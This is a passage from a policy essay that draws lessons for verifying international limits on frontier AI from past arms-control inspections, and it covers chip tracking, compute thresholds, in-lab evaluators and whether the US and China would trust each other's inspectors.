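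An article in the IAEA's own bulletin later blamed the whole nuclear community for having no measures to catch a state that set out to deceive it. To remedy this, the Additional Protocol of 1997 requires governments to declare much more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also allows inspectors to visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

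In 2024, IAEA inspectors worked in 190 states. For 75 of them, all with the Additional Protocol, the agency concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61 with the protocol and 31 without it, the agency could confirm this only for the material that governments had declared. Similarly, a clean report on an AI laboratory's declared data centres would not rule out undeclared ones.

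The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons accept safeguards voluntarily, and only at sites the International Atomic Energy Agency selects from those they offer. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency counts ten such sites across the five countries, out of more than 1,300 inspected worldwide. Safeguards do not cover warheads. An AI inspectorate that copied this arrangement would inspect countries without frontier laboratories most closely.

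A finding also has little effect unless states act on it. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran refused to let inspectors into the damaged ones and said safe access was impossible. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and said in a joint statement with Iran that the decision had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Both can veto any action by the Council. If an AI inspectorate reported the United States or China to the Council, the accused state could likewise veto the response.

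### Rivals who inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union never let the IAEA count their weapons, but they eventually let each other do it. They started by measuring the size of underground nuclear tests, which a 1974 treaty limited to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the Americans were misreading the evidence, because the rock under the Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada and makes explosions look larger.

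In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear bomb while the other's scientists measured it on site. The visitors lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the blast crushed it, which gives the size of the explosion without revealing the bomb's design. The results supported the seismologists. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new checking rules, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty finally took effect. The experiment worked partly because the question was narrow and both sides wanted to answer it.

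Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine that showed enough of a missile to tell the two apart. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. By the American account, Russia began testing the missile that Washington later called a violation after the inspections had ended. Russia denied that the missile broke the treaty.

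Under the START treaties on long-range weapons, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors saw how many there were but not what they looked like. Inspectors could use a radiation detector to check any object the host declared was not a warhead. However good the equipment was, the inspections depended on the political relationship. Inspectors made 328 visits under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and Russia never let them resume.

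Brazil and Argentina built the only permanent inspectorate of this kind. Both had run secret enrichment programmes, and in the 1980s their presidents began showing each other the plants. In 1991, before either country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they founded a joint agency, ABACC, in which Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. The IAEA also checks both countries, under an agreement with the two governments and ABACC.

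In 2004 Brazil put up screens to hide the centrifuges in its new enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors, saying it was protecting a commercial secret. Under a compromise, inspectors could see the pipes and valves around the machines, which let them track the uranium without studying the centrifuges. Brazil and Argentina had advantages that the United States and China lack, since both had moved from military to civilian rule and neither expected a war with the other.

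### Three universal treaties

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the best example of a universal body inspecting great powers. Its inspectors watched Russia destroy about 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons by 2017 and the United States destroy about 28,000 tonnes by 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, but nobody seriously doubts that the declared stocks are gone. This was a favourable case for inspection because neither country still wanted the weapons and inspectors learned little of military value by watching.

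Undeclared weapons were harder to verify, as in Iraq. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical it was, and Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but in its first 25 years no member did. American law also allows the president to refuse such an inspection and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. A body open to every state can therefore have strong formal powers that its most powerful members have already limited.

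The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its founders, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a huge germ-weapons programme. In 1979 a leak of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists believed them. The West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Whistleblowers can evidently expose violations that a treaty without inspectors misses, but Pasechnik came forward about fifteen years after Biopreparat was set up.

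The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has working sensors but is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. More than 300 stations and laboratories already monitor shock waves and underwater sound and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton. Every member can study the data, and the sensors need no access to a test site. But on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

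### Openness against security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom reach deals of this kind because the openness needed to show that each side is complying also helps a rival choose targets. If proving compliance requires more openness than a state can safely allow, there is no deal, even when both sides would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq complained of spying, and American intelligence did use the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

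A little arithmetic shows how much openness a deal might need. Suppose that inspectors make n independent checks and each has a chance d of catching a cheat. The chance that at least one succeeds is

q = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

For d = 0.2 and n = 10 this is about 89 per cent, so many weak checks can add up to a strong one. Let P be the penalty for being caught and G the gain from cheating. If the cheat keeps the gain even when caught, as a state that had already built a superintelligence might, cheating does not pay if

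q × P > G.

With one check, the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain, but with ten it would have to be only about 12 per cent larger.

Inspections also expose a state's secrets. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to a state, each check does it 1 unit of harm by exposing secrets, and the gain from cheating is 0.8 of the penalty. Inspectors need eight checks to push q, the overall chance of catching a cheat, above 0.8, so the state would lose 8 to gain 6 and would refuse. If better instruments raised d, the chance that a single check catches cheating, to 0.4, four checks would be enough. The state would then lose only 4 and would accept. Covers on warheads and screens around centrifuges helped by reducing what each check exposed.

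The checks also have to fail independently, but one trick can defeat several at once. Suppose ten checks have an 89 per cent chance of detecting a secret site if it is on the list of sites to check. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the site is on nobody's list, the chance of detecting it falls to 0.7 × 0.89, or about 62 per cent.

Frontier AI makes the trade-off worse in one respect, because a visitor who copies a model's weights has the model itself, unlike a visitor who sees a missile silo. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of three kinds of nuclear agreement with lessons for AI, nevertheless concludes that verifying AI need be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided that governments prepare. They would need secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing what runs on it. They would also need to set up an incomplete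 inspection system early, so that they could close its gaps quickly once leaders wanted a deal.

### What inspectors could check in AI

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the secretary-general's scientific advisers, lists what an inspector might want to confirm about a model: the properties of its training run, the safety tests its developer carried out, their results and the model's later uses. Most verification plans begin with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and only a few companies make the best ones.

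| What to check | Main methods | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where known chips are | Inspectors count them; servers time their replies | Visits could start now | Chips that nobody declared |
| Hidden data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, informants | Governments can do this alone | Small or well-disguised sites |
| What the chips are computing | Network taps and repeated calculations | Trials on a few racks | Conflict with encryption |
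| How a company divides its compute | Audited records | Detailed proposals | Work filed under a false label |
| What a model can do | Outside evaluators | In use at some American companies | Secrecy about the evidence |

#### Chips and data centres

Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says such visits could begin immediately if governments granted access. Visits are expensive, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends them mainly for risky exports. It says video tours are cheaper but warns that the host could stage them or fake them with AI.

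A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, cannot reply to a server there in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so a reply that takes 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. The method depends on authenticating the chip, and it does not work while the chip is switched off in a crate.

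None of this finds chips that a government hid before the count began. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes this as a basic imbalance, because a state can prove what it did far more easily than what it did not do. Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for the missing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and informants. The chips would then be gathered at monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Later, devices built into the chips would do more of the monitoring, allowing fewer visits and more freedom to run permitted programs.

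Plan A depends on similar tracking. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short news summary, says that the plan aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips at audited sites and allows one to two years to develop the technology. Even that high target would leave 150,000 of every ten million chips untracked. The group considered a scenario in which China hides a secret project beneath a hydroelectric dam, and thought the project would probably fail. But in *Additional Research for Plan A*, the team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

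#### Training runs

Knowing where the chips are does not show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips could report how much compute a job used without disclosing the model. Such a report is useful only if the chips' owner cannot forge it, which is hard to ensure when the owner might be a government with its own chip engineers.

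A second approach requires less trust in the chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that tap the cables between a data centre's servers and record the traffic. The operator declares what the servers were doing, and a separate secure cluster repeats a random sample of the calculations. If the answers match the recording, the declaration was true for that sample. The cluster releases only a short result in a format both sides have agreed in advance. Both sides have to trust some simple analogue components, which either can examine, but no digital parts.

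An advantage of this method is that a computer can make many more checks than a person can. If 1 per cent of the declared calculations were false, repeating 300 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing at least one false calculation. The repetitions reveal nothing to the visiting side if the cluster does not leak data.

The equipment is still at the prototype stage. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds it and so has an interest in the field, is testing taps and repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a start-up called Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where one problem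 came up. Taps cannot read encrypted traffic, which the strictest security standards require inside the data centre. The participants discussed ways around this, but it is another case of the trade-off between openness and security.

### What happens to compute limits

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), citing remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better methods. He also said that rules starting at 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, and that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

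Haydn Belfield's plan for an international agency requires notice of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Amodei had already proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ in June, for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The draft superintelligence treaty bans runs above 10²⁴, which would still cover these models unless they used less than a hundredth of Belfield's threshold. But a lower limit is harder to enforce, because a secret project needs fewer chips to exceed it. The table shows how long Nvidia H100 chips would need, running together at 40 per cent of their top speed.

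| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The draft treaty's limit of sixteen chips outside monitored sites looks sensible, since a group that obeyed it would need five years to complete a banned training run. The bigger danger is a hidden store of 10,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in a month. An inspector who visited twice a year, as the IAEA did in Iraq, would probably arrive after the run had finished.

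Better training methods would make secret training easier to hide. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a model that would take 10,000 hidden chips 290 days to train today would take them a month in about two years.

A day after the disclosure, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that it was bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Plan A's openness about research is safe only while governments watch every cluster large enough to use it, which is harder if smaller clusters are enough. Another user replied that Anthropic had spoken of "most" models, so its strongest ones may have needed more compute. That reply is fair. Compute limits have lost some of their margin, but they are still a good way to identify which companies to inspect, though a weaker way to decide which models are dangerous.

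Some researchers would therefore limit what a model has learned instead of what it cost. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text, so a lower figure means a stronger model. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), the Anthropic article that came with the disclosure, welcomes the idea but points to drawbacks. Loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code, so a limit on loss would not restrict improvements made then. An inspector would also need access to the model to run it on text that its developer had never seen.

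### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators already enter some American laboratories. In autumn 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what it had to leave out. Listing the omissions is honest, but readers still have to trust METR, and an official in Beijing has no particular reason to. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Several evaluators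 who agree would be more convincing than one, though all of them would be there at Anthropic's invitation.

A more accountable version would resemble a financial audit. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a company log every job its chips run and label it as work that makes models more capable or as something else, such as serving customers. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share of its computing used to improve models from 66 to 20 per cent and use the freed chips to serve customers.

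The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other" category. If a tenth of that category were really research on stronger models, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one such project. If a fiftieth were, the chance would be only 45 per cent. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million H100 chips, 6 per cent of its compute is 60,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations in five days.

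AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need no new technology to verify a slowdown. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's laboratories, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of chip activity. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes. Inspectors could question staff and use AI to search the records. They could check things that counting chips would not reveal, such as whether AI systems were designing their successors without human help. They might also check whether extra training made a model safer or merely more capable.

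One objection to inspection is that inspectors would learn the laboratories' valuable secrets. The article replies that laboratories already leak through hackers, spies and staff who change jobs, so inspection would add little. That is probably true of research ideas and less true of complete models. The United States accuses China of extracting abilities from American systems and restricts the chips it may rent, so it is unlikely to give Chinese officials access to those systems. The article also cites the inspectors who counted warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, but those warheads were covered and the inspectors did not learn how to build one, whereas someone who can read a laboratory's code can learn how to build its model.

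Whole-lab inspection still seems the best available way to verify limits on research, which satellites cannot observe. Governments could reduce the risk of leaks by letting inspectors read files only on the laboratory's premises and by denying them access to model weights. They would also need to track chips, because inspectors in declared laboratories cannot see undeclared ones.

### Who would believe the inspectors

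A US-led body would have the most expertise, since many of the people who can test a frontier model work for American companies or institutes. It could enter American laboratories and share secrets among allies. But China would not admit its inspectors, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept its findings that American companies were complying. Verification equipment would raise the same doubt. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants CAISI and industry to lead a consortium that would build test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. That would speed up the technology's development, but Chinese engineers would look for back doors in anything the consortium made. The Soviet Union and the United States dealt with a similar worry by letting the host country examine inspectors' equipment before they used it.

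Findings from a universal body would carry more weight with most governments. However, such a body would have difficulty hiring people who understand the newest models and protecting what they learned. The IAEA has kept information confidential reasonably well, but a state may refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used that right to bar some of the most experienced. A universal body would also depend on American and Chinese consent for the inspections that matter most. The OPCW got similar consent from Russia and the United States, but for weapons that both had decided to give up.

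Under a US–China arrangement, each government would rely on inspectors it had chosen, as the Soviet Union and the United States did. This is the strongest argument for a two-power core. Outsiders could also place some trust in a joint finding, because either government would usually gain by exposing the other. They could trust it much less if both governments had the same thing to hide, such as a military project.

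Brazil and Argentina avoided much of this problem by having the IAEA inspect alongside their joint agency. An AI version might have American and Chinese inspectors check the laboratories while a wider body ran the secure clusters that repeat calculations, in a country acceptable to both governments. The wider body would see only whether the results matched. It could also collect satellite images and electricity data for every member to examine, as the nuclear test-ban network does with its data on shock waves. Smaller states could report on the data centres and chip dealers in their territory. Reports from Singapore and Malaysia would be useful because Chinese companies have rented American chips there.

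Washington and Beijing have not agreed to anything of this kind, and the repeated-calculation equipment has so far run on only a few racks. The two governments could test the equipment without accepting any limit on training. Each could let the other measure a single declared training run, much as the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988. The host would choose the site and date, and the visitor would compare its measurement with what the laboratory had reported.
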